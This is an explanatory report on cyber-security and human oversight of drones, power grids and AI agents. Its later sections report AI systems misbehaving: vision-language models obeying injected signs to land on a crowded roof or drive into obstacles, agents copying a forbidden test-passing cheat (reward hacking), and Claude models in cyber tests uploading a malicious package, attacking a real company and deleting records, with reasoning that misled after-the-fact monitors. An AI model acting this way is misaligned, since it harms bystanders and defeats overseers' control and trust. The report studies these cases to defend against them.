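During the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E fired a weapon at a suspected Serbian radar and steered it using pictures from its infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the human "fail-safe", a person who can stop a system when it starts to go wrong. The crew's check would have worked just as well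 if an adversary had supplied the coordinates.

Scharre also argues that people have some resistance to hacking because they can question an order that makes no sense. An operator given the coordinates of their own base as a target can dismiss them as an error, whereas software would attack the base unless a programmer had anticipated that case.

### Spotting a hijacked drone by eye

A spoofer who slowly shifts a drone's apparent position can get past automatic checks, but the drone's camera still shows the ground actually below it. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at Duke University that tested whether operators could use the camera to detect spoofing.

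Thirty-six people each supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. They sent the drones to targets, counted road junctions in the camera picture and steered around danger zones. When they received a warning that a drone might be under attack, they compared its camera picture with its position on the map and decided whether to take control and send it home. Seven of the 15 warnings were false alarms.

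Participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 84 per cent of the false alarms. They had practised with the controls but had no special training in detecting attacks. Twelve lost at least one drone through a wrong decision.

Doubling the number of drones did not significantly affect how well participants judged the warnings, but they flew worse, and their average damage score from danger zones rose from 9.6 to 31.4. Participants who spent longer on a warning were less accurate, perhaps because the difficult cases took longer.

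The task was easier than a real one in several ways. The warning told participants which drone to check, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed an attack by themselves. The simulated attacker also turned the drone by 30 to 60 degrees, a much more obvious change than a slow drift. And about half the warnings were real, while a fleet that is rarely attacked would produce mostly false ones. If operators kept the same accuracy, 1,000 warnings would lead to these results:

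| Share of warnings that are real | Attacks recognised | Healthy drones sent home | Share of recalled drones under attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 53% (as in the experiment) | 416 | 75 | 85% |
| 10% | 78 | 144 | 35% |
| 1% | 8 | 158 | 5% |

In the last row, the operator interrupts about 20 healthy flights for every attack they stop. Real operators would probably do worse, because people tend to miss more signals when signals are rare and the watch is long.

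Error rates also varied with the ground features that participants used to check the drone's location. In 641 attempts, they made errors 15 per cent of the time when they compared road patterns, 19 per cent when they used landmarks and 20 per cent when they used changes in terrain. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) modelled how participants moved from one action to the next and found two main detection strategies, which did not differ significantly in accuracy.

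Elfar and colleagues used the results to design a planner that chooses the drone's route and when the operator should check the camera. They asked people to rate how similar 100 pairs of places looked, then trained a program to predict where an operator would notice a mismatch. The planner favours those places and limits the number of checks so the operator has time for other work.

The planner treats the mission as a game between the drone and an attacker. At each step the drone updates its estimated position, while the attacker can push the drone's true position slightly off course. The error builds up until a successful check replaces the estimated position with the true one. The drone can't detect these pushes between checks, so the planner has to choose a route that works against any sequence of them.

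In this model, an operator has the same chance of recognising an attack at every check. If that chance is 78 per cent and the checks are independent, the chance of missing the attack twice is 0.22 squared, or about 5 per cent. But someone who mistakes one road junction for another may well make the same mistake a minute later, so the second check should be made at a different place.

The method also requires authentic video. GPS spoofing doesn't affect the camera, but an attacker who runs software on the drone could falsify both the video and the position.

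### Trusting the wrong instrument

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports even when other evidence contradicts it. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it in 30 student pilots. They falsified navigation or speed readings on the main flight display in three scenarios, without setting off any alarm.

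The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, enough time for an aircraft flying at 120 knots to cover almost 3 kilometres. The most experienced group took 42 seconds and the beginners 52. All the pilots seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. This was a sensible guess, but some then followed the wrong emergency procedure and ignored correct readings from other instruments.

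The pilots spent about 71 per cent of their viewing time on the group of displays that included the false readings. In the first scenario, a map on another screen still showed the aircraft's true position because the simulator could not falsify it, so a pilot could have discovered the deviation by comparing the map with the false readings. Less experienced pilots more often relied on the GPS despite visible inconsistencies. But pilots at every level of experience were about equally likely to look for evidence that supported their first explanation.

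Durieux and colleagues call these findings about bias exploratory. A single analyst judged whether each pilot showed a given bias, using unvalidated measures. The pilots also had no air traffic controller to help them. Two of the scenarios falsified airspeed as well, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure rather than satellite signals. Those two are better evidence of how pilots react to a false instrument reading than to GPS spoofing.

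Overtrust has killed people in combat. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. People were in the loop for both engagements, but Scharre blames "unwarranted trust" in the automation. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed. The operators had the authority to stop the launch but didn't use it.

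Human operators can also make mistakes when they take over from automation. In 2009, the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots recognised the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and automated functions that were hard to understand. Lack of practice can add to such confusion, because people do a job by hand less often once a machine does it routinely. An attacker who disables the machine forces them to take over without warning.

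### False displays and stolen controls

Even a sceptical operator may miss an attack if the attacker controls the display. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them during the attack, so the staff's screens showed nothing wrong.

When attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, staff "watched helplessly", according to *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016). At about 3:30 p.m., operators at a regional power company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect power lines. The same thing happened at a second company about half an hour later, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). At a third, in the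 Kyiv region, the attackers sent commands to the control system from their own software. Altogether, they opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers.

Investigators found malware on the Ukrainian power companies' computers, but SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concludes that none of it could have caused the outage. The attackers cut the power by using the companies' own control systems. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's industrial control systems team, ICS-CERT, reports that the companies believed the attackers had obtained valid login details beforehand. The American investigators interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not examine the technical evidence themselves.

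Employees probably also gave the attackers their first way in. They received emails with infected Word and Excel files, and some of the emails appeared to come from Ukrainian government bodies. When employees opened a file, a message prompted them to enable macros, small programs inside the document, which then installed the malware. The attackers didn't need a software flaw for this step. They later entered the control networks through remote-access connections that seem to have required no second proof of identity.

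The attackers also prepared for the operators' response:

| What the attackers did | How it hindered the response |
|---|---|
| Corrupted the devices that connected substations to the control centres | Operators could not close the breakers remotely |
| Made thousands of calls to one company's call centre | Customers could not get through to report outages |
| Scheduled backup power supplies to switch off | Data centres and telephone systems lost power |
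| Erased essential data on computers | Staff could not start the machines |

The companies took their control systems offline, sent engineers to operate the substations by hand, and restored power within six hours. More than two months later, they were still operating the substations manually because they could not control the breakers remotely. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's electricity system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

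The operators could not prevent the outage, but engineers kept it short by travelling to the substations and using manual controls that the attackers could not reach. Staff at the Polish plant later played a similar role when they restored their controllers from backups. A company that removes manual controls or field crews to save money would lose this protection. According to SANS and E-ISAC, the attackers may have found these companies attractive because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely.

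Staff might have caught the attack much earlier. Idaho National Laboratory lists 48 signs that the attackers' preparations could have produced, beginning with emails in May 2014, and judges that people had a good chance of noticing 34 of them. That count was made in hindsight, whereas employees would have seen the signs one at a time among thousands of ordinary messages and alerts. Antivirus software was not reliable either, as only 16 of 52 products recognised the infected file from the May 2014 campaign.

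ICS-CERT advises companies to practise operating or shutting down safely while an attacker is using the control system against them. Staff following a plan that covers only malfunctions may restart the system and trust its readings, which would give control back to the attacker.

### What a human fail-safe needs

Scharre argues for keeping a person involved mainly because a person can limit the damage when a system fails. He accepts that complex systems will sometimes fail and that operators may not realise it until the first harm has occurred. The amount of further harm depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system acts and how long someone takes to correct it.

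Suppose an air-defence battery with 16 missiles begins firing at friendly aircraft, one every 15 seconds. If a supervisor stops it a minute after the first launch, it will have fired only four or five missiles. Without a supervisor, it fires all 16. If a person has to approve each launch, the firing can stop after the first mistake. Requiring approval adds slack to a tightly coupled system, so one wrong decision doesn't automatically lead to the next.

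The Patriot case provides some evidence that human operators limit the damage. Scharre notes that operators regained control after each mistaken launch, and he thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft. Nobody used such a version in the war, so his comparison is hypothetical. But the problem that led to the Tornado's loss was likely to recur. The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar.

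For a person to be useful as a fail-safe, several conditions have to hold:

- **Time.** If the battery fired one missile a second, it would be empty before the supervisor could react. Scharre calls the steering wheel of a self-driving car an "illusion of control" when the car is moving at high speed in dense traffic and the driver isn't paying attention.
- **Information.** The operator needs enough accurate information to recognise the problem. The F-15E crew had a clear picture 12 seconds before impact, while Stuxnet's replayed readings took this away from the staff at Natanz.
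- **A working means to intervene.** Scharre points out that crews on ships and bases can physically disable the automated weapons beside them. A remote supervisor depends on software and a radio link, and the same attack that makes a weapon misbehave may also block the command to stop it.
- **Training and active involvement.** Someone who approves every recommendation by habit is in the loop only in name.

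The operators in Ukraine who saw the cursors move had information but little time, and they soon could no longer intervene from the control room. The engineers regained control by going to the substations. The search team in the invented example can't physically reach a drone in flight, so the equivalent would be a way to stop it that doesn't rely on the ground station's software, such as a separate radio with its own key.

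### One operator, many vehicles

These conditions become harder to meet as one person supervises more vehicles. Suppose each drone asks for help once an hour on average, and each request takes the operator two minutes. If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times s$$

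Here *b* is the share of the operator's time that requests take up, and *s* is the average time per request.

| Drones | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

An attacker can cause the result in the last row even when there are only ten drones by tripling the number of requests, for example with brief bursts of false data. A single spoofer may also cause all ten drones to request help at once, and the last would wait about 18 minutes.

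If the drones stop while they wait for the operator, the attacker has halted the mission, but if they carry on, they act without the operator's approval. The designer can reduce the harm by having the drones return home or hold position only for the most dangerous decisions, but a larger fleet still needs either more operators or fewer requests.

Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, call this kind of overload an informational denial-of-service attack. The attacker hides the real attack among many feints, so that operators respond later and make worse judgements. The calls to the Ukrainian call centre were a simpler version that blocked real reports. An attacker can also succeed by attacking rarely. Huang and Zhu cite research showing that people are more likely to fall for phishing emails when they seldom receive them. Filtering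 out duplicate alarms would help against feints, and occasional realistic tests against rare attacks.

Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, treat the human analyst as both a check on the machines and a possible source of compromise, and propose testing people and machines during the mission. In their simulation, ground vehicles photograph objects, an AI system classifies the pictures, and the analyst helps when the AI system is uncertain. A command centre mixes in bait tasks with known answers, such as a planted object for a vehicle or a familiar image for the analyst. If a member's trust score falls too low, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI system or replaces the analyst.

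Wan and colleagues also put a price on human judgement. Each classification costs 0.1 if the AI system does it and 1 if the analyst does. They score a mission as

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{share correct} - (1-w) \times \text{total cost}$$

where *w* is the importance of accuracy relative to cost. In their example, the AI system gets two out of three images right at a cost of 0.3, while the analyst gets all three right at a cost of 3. With *w* at 0.7, the AI system scores 0.38 and the analyst scores −0.2. The analyst comes out ahead only if *w* is above about 0.89. This might make sense when a wrong classification could lead to an attack on civilians, but would be hard to justify for a routine survey.

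The abstract of *DASH* reports about 80 per cent mission success under high attack rates, eight times the baseline, but its list of contributions gives 60 per cent under high attack frequencies. Both figures come from a simulation that assumes a secure command centre and a supply of replacement vehicles, AI systems and analysts. Real attackers might learn to recognise the bait. A bribed analyst could identify every familiar image correctly and lie only about the one that matters, so an important decision would still need a second person.

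## Does more autonomy shrink the exposure or move it?

A drone that makes more of its own decisions depends less on its radio links, so an adversary gains less by jamming or hijacking them. But the mission then depends more on the drone's software and on how well it interprets its surroundings, and the operator may be unable to call the drone back. Both armies in Ukraine have made this trade-off on a large scale because jamming so often cut off drones piloted by radio.

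### Three ways to guide a drone

Instead of radio, some drones use an optical fibre that unwinds behind them and carries the video and the pilot's commands. The Atlantic Council dates the first use of these drones at scale to August 2024, when Russia sent them against Ukrainian forces that depended on a single supply road into the Kursk region. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, write that the fibre "removed the EW attack surface" (EW is electronic warfare, such as jamming). It also made the drones heavier, slower and harder to control. Early fibres were 5 to 15 kilometres long, but RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports some of 50 kilometres.

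Another option keeps the radio but lets software take over for the last part of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes add-on modules, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that can recognise a target and steer the drone to it. According to Trench Art, small quadcopters got such guidance at scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, as saying that this guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Part of that gain comes from replacing difficult manual steering rather than from resisting jammers.

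For the search team's drones, the three designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it removes | What it adds or keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | Most of the need to trust the drone's own judgement | A link that an adversary can jam, listen to or send false orders through |
| Guided through a fibre | Jamming and false orders on the link to the operator | A fibre that can break, adds weight and leads back to the operator |
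| Autonomous in the last phase | The need for a working link during the final approach | Software that an adversary can deceive, and no recall if the link is down |

Fibre would replace only four of the team's 15 radio links, the ones between the station and the drones. The drones would still need radio to share positions with one another and with the crewed aircraft. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), a US Army publication, adds that fibres glint in the light, and that several leading back to one place reveal where the operators are. Fibres also break more easily when a drone circles an object, which a search drone often has to do.

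The main loss with last-phase autonomy is the operator's chance to change their mind. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover its last 1,000 metres. The F-15E crew over Kosovo steered their weapon away from a church with three seconds left, but an operator could not redirect a drone whose link an adversary had jammed.

Longer missions out of contact create further problems. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard (2017) asks how operators would know that an adversary had not compromised a weapon on such a mission, and whether they could still patch it, recall it or shut it down. A longer mission also gives the adversary more time to find a flaw. Vignard adds that operators who are used to surprising but useful decisions from a machine lose one of the signs that something is wrong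 with it.

A separate radio for recalling the vehicle would bring back some of the exposure that autonomy removed. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh warn that extra links meant for resilience often let an attacker push a vehicle onto a weaker link or into a mode without authentication. A recall link therefore needs at least as much protection as the main one.

Autonomy can also make failures less frequent but more widespread. Suppose jamming has a 20 per cent chance of stopping each of four radio-piloted drones, independently of the others. Autonomous versions ignore the jamming, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the adversary has a decoy that fools their shared software:

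| Design | Average number of drones lost | Chance of losing all four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Piloted by radio | 0.8 | 0.16% |
| Autonomous, same software | 0.2 | 5% |

The comparison understates the risk of radio links, because one strong jammer may reach all four drones at once. But an operator can move away from a jammer or change frequency during the mission, while a software flaw remains until someone fixes it. Vignard notes that using different software in each machine would limit the damage but make the machines harder to integrate.

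### Fooling a drone's vision

Engineers build most modern machine vision by training a program on many example images instead of writing rules for what a person or a vehicle looks like. An attacker can sometimes find a pattern that makes the program misread a scene but would not confuse a human viewer.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used this weakness against consumer drones that follow a person. The tracking software draws a box around the person in the camera picture, and the drone moves to keep the box the same size. For a camera with a fixed zoom, represented by the constant *k*,

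$$\text{height of box} = k \times \frac{\text{height of tracked object}}{\text{distance}}$$

The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern, and the tracker's bounding box shrinks to a small part of it. The drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer. If that part of the umbrella is half as tall as the person, the drone has to halve its distance, for example from 12 metres to 6, to restore the box to its original size.

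Xie and colleagues tested each of three commercial drones in ten flights without knowing how its tracking software worked:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in six flights; within 6 m in three; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Six crashes |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Eight crashes |

These tests used real products outdoors, which makes them stronger evidence than most work in this field. However, six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues point out that the same method could also protect someone from a stalker's drone.

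They also used recorded video to test the attack against existing defences. One defence raises an alarm if the box stops moving the way a pedestrian would. It detected 61 per cent of basic attacks, but only 3 per cent after the researchers adjusted the pattern to keep the box's movement plausible. A spoofer who shifts a position slowly gets past a navigation filter for much the same reason. A second sensor that measured the distance to the person directly could reveal the attack, because it would not depend on the size of the box.

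Robot arms have a similar weakness when a single learned model turns camera images and a spoken or written task directly into movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that attacks using printed patches succeeded 79 per cent of the time against such a model when the attacker had no inside knowledge of it. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, since the model failed 24 per cent of its tasks with no patch in view and 40 per cent with a harmless one. In a separate demonstration, the patch made a real arm abandon its task and hold still. The arm resumed when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

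### When a sign becomes an order

Some newer machines use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and replies in text. The model processes the operator's order and the camera picture, then writes the next action for ordinary control software to carry out. This can help a drone cope with situations its programmers did not foresee. But the model may also follow instructions written on a sign in the picture. An adversary could already blind or deceive a drone's camera, and if the drone uses such a model, the adversary can also give it orders through the camera.

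Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with signs that they had tuned against the models. In one task, a simulated drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign directed it to the crowded one. In another, a small real robot car had to stop behind an obstacle, and the sign told it to proceed. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose what the attacker wanted:

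| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone landing | 0% | 73% | 16% | 66% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

In one of the car trials, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to go forward. The model had identified the danger, so a better camera would not have prevented the mistake.

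Simpler notes work less often. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to put fruit in a blue basket. They tested each of 20 hostile notes and one harmless note with three table layouts and three wordings of the operator's order, running every combination ten times on each of three models, for 5,670 trials. The hostile notes succeeded in 27 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. The models wrote plans from photographs, and no robot arm carried them out.

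Samarakoon and colleagues distinguished whether a model's explanation mentioned the note from whether the model then followed it. The explanation mentioned the note in almost every successful attack, but in many other cases the model mentioned the note and did not follow it. A model can therefore resist an attack because it rejects the note or because it overlooks it. Resistance that comes from overlooking the note may disappear as models get better at reading. Burbano and colleagues suspected a similar effect when their signs transferred better to GPT-4o than to InternVL, which they attributed to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

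*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of over 80 per cent against a ground vehicle with a camera, in attacks that did not require probing the vehicle's model beforehand. Several experiments are therefore evidence that the weakness exists, but their success rates were measured on models that have since been replaced, and depend heavily on how much effort went into each sign.

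Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, having it check the plan in a separate step, and masking the text before the model saw the picture. Each substantially reduced the attack's success rate. But a search drone that ignores all writing can't read a house number or a plea for help painted on a roof.

### Agents that read and act

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps using tools, such as those for searching the web, editing files or sending email. Suppose the search team uses an agent to prepare missions. The agent reads weather reports and emails from local residents, and it can change the flight plans.

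Before the team had an agent, anyone could email the team, but only a staff member could change a flight plan, so a person stood between the two interfaces. The agent joins them because the model that reads the email also has permission to change the plan. A conventional program can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as text and may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and the sign on the roof is a physical version of it.

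The number of possible attack routes is the number of content sources multiplied by the number of permissions, so an agent that reads five kinds of outside content and holds eight permissions has 40. Authenticating the sender removes only some of them, since an honest colleague may forward a malicious document. People also let attacks through, as when Ukrainian power company employees opened infected attachments, but an agent may act within seconds and without anyone noticing. Limiting the agent's permissions reduces the number of harmful actions it can take.

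When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. An agent that can only read web pages may pass hostile text to another that can change flight plans, so checking each agent's permissions separately can miss this path of attack.

### How cheating spread among 256 agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without an adversary. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only with a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

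Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were planted to submit correct code. Of the remaining agents, 11 per cent cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent did three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

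That comparison alone cannot prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because an agent's position in the network determined what it saw. Vaid's smaller experiments directly controlled what agents saw. Adding one cheat marked "accepted" to a shared record raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent among agents running GPT-4.1. The agents may have taken the label as permission, or the cheat may have shown them a method that worked, and both explanations have some support.

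Catching the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that saw the cheats and the reviewer's verdicts, 59 cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents helped more, holding cheating in the networks to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them.

The results show cheating spreading through the networks, but nobody was trying to take them over, and the planted cheater only submitted code. An adversary who controlled one agent might be able to exploit the same tendency, but Vaid did not test that. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

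The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival, so the ranking may depend on the task. If all the agents in a network run the same susceptible model, they share its weakness, as drones with identical software do.

### The link that was supposed to be closed

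In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test setup had left the connection open.

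| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped once it recognised that they were real |
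| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

No outsider attacked the test setup. The open connection led out of it and exposed organisations that had no part in the exercise. Similarly, a misconfiguration in the private mobile network in Poland opened connections that the sites did not need.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. But the open connection doesn't fully explain the models' behavior. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos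 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous.

The bias also affected one of the safeguards. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Such a monitor has the same problem as an operator whose only display is under the attacker's control. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

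Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents, since each run involved only one model. These are the company's own findings, and it has given the research organisation METR access to the records for an independent investigation. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth case.

Closing a misconfigured connection would not have prevented two other incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. The testers needed limits on what the model could do online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI needed an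 environment that the models could not break out of.

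## Can isolation stop one compromised part from taking the rest?

Designers who isolate components assume that an attacker will eventually control one of them, so they limit what each component can read, change or command. Someone who takes over a drone's camera software should not get the flight controls as well. The best-documented test of this idea took place on an American military helicopter between 2013 and 2017.

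### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. Suppose the six components of the search team can send one another three kinds of message: reports, orders and changes to settings. With no restrictions, each component can send all three kinds to five partners, which makes 90 permissions. The mission needs only 34 of these, 30 for every component to send reports to every other and 4 for the station to send orders to the four drones. Nobody needs to change settings in flight. An attacker who captured a drone would then have 5 permissions instead of 15, and could send false reports but not give orders or change settings.

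Network segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them, except over approved connections. The team could put the office computers and the ground station in separate zones and let only finished flight plans pass between them. The private mobile network in Poland had no such barriers between sites, which is how the attackers got from a wind farm to a power plant.

Least privilege depends on authenticated commands, because a drone can't limit itself to the station's commands unless it can verify that they came from the station. A key shared by the whole team, as in PX4's message signing, isn't enough to verify that.

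Under zero trust, a component's place in the network doesn't give it access. The receiver checks the sender's identity and permissions for every request, so a drone connected to the station by cable gets no more access than one connected by radio. The system still depends on trusting whatever does the checking, because an attacker who controls the computer running the check can switch it off. On a drone, many programs share one computer, so the check has to run beneath them all, in the kernel.

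### The helicopter before the changes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to build vehicle software with mathematical proof of its security. The programme's largest test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes a flight computer that kept the helicopter in the air and a mission computer that communicated with the ground station and managed the camera. The mission computer ran about 87,000 lines of code on Linux, with no barriers between components.

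Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the helicopter, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack it, and they broke in within an hour. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues blame the break-in on configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

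### What the seL4 proof covers

The programme rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does only an operating system's most basic jobs, such as dividing memory among programs and passing messages between them. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, few enough for its developers to prove that the code behaves as specified. A computer program checks each step of the proof.

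A program running on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it. When the camera software tries to send a message over a channel, the kernel checks for a capability for that channel and blocks the message if there is none. The camera software can't forge a capability because the kernel stores them all.

Klein and colleagues describe four main results:

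| Proved property | What it means for the camera software |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel that confines it does only what the kernel's specification describes |
| Authority confinement | It can never gain more rights than the access policy allows |
| Integrity | It can't change data that the policy doesn't let it change |
| Confidentiality | It can't read another component's data, such as encryption keys, without permission |

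These results depend on assumptions about the hardware and exclude, for example, attacks that exploit defective memory chips. They also exclude timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long operations take. In 2018 the full chain of proofs, down to the instructions the processor executes, was up to date for one family of ARM processors. The Little Bird's mission computer had an Intel chip, so the proof for the version of seL4 that flew was less complete.

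Even a correct kernel enforces whatever rules engineers give it. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry could break the isolation between components. The developers therefore wrote a tool that generates these settings from a description of the components and their permitted connections, and proves that the settings match the description. But they had only an informal argument that the description supports claims such as "only the ground station can steer the helicopter."

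Drivers, the programs that operate hardware devices, caused the most trouble in practice. Proving a driver correct requires an accurate model of the device, which manufacturers rarely supply. Rockwell Collins found errors even in the manufacturers' written specifications. On the small quadcopter the programme used for development, one driver made the system fail under heavy load. Engineers spent at least a person-month on the problem and fixed it only two weeks before a demonstration.

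### Separating the camera from the flight controls

Boeing's own engineers, rather than specialists in proof, did most of the work on the helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of the method:

1. Engineers run the existing mission software on seL4 inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that confines the software. This adds no security yet, because everything is still in one compartment.
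2. They split the software into several compartments and allow only the necessary messages between them.
3. They rewrite the most critical parts in a language that prevents common memory errors, and run them directly on seL4.
4. They assess the whole system from the strength of the barriers and of the software in each compartment.

In the finished helicopter, the camera software and the data recorder each had its own compartment. Both kept most of their old code and ran on Linux, so the engineers expected them to have flaws. A new component authenticated messages from the ground. Another checked whether the sender had the right level of authority, since one ground station may control the camera while another steers. A third enforced a geofence.

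The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had proved correct. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer separated it from the outside world. The mission computer needed a new processor because the old one lacked features that seL4 uses to isolate virtual machines. Owners of other old vehicles may have to replace hardware for the same reason.

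### What the red team could and couldn't do

The red team had the design documents, the source code and the results of the engineers' analysis. DARPA reports that the team spent six weeks trying to break into the modified helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team full administrator rights in the camera compartment, as if it had already hacked the camera software, but the team couldn't break out of that compartment.

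Two quadcopter flights in April 2017 provided a more direct comparison. In each, an attacker started inside the virtual machine that ran the camera software. One version of the quadcopter had a flaw in the barrier around that machine, which let the attacker replace the encryption keys, lock out the ground station and land the quadcopter in "hostile" territory. On the secure version, the attacker couldn't reach the keys and instead overloaded the virtual machine until it crashed. The camera stopped working, but the operator kept control of the flight and restarted the camera software within seconds.

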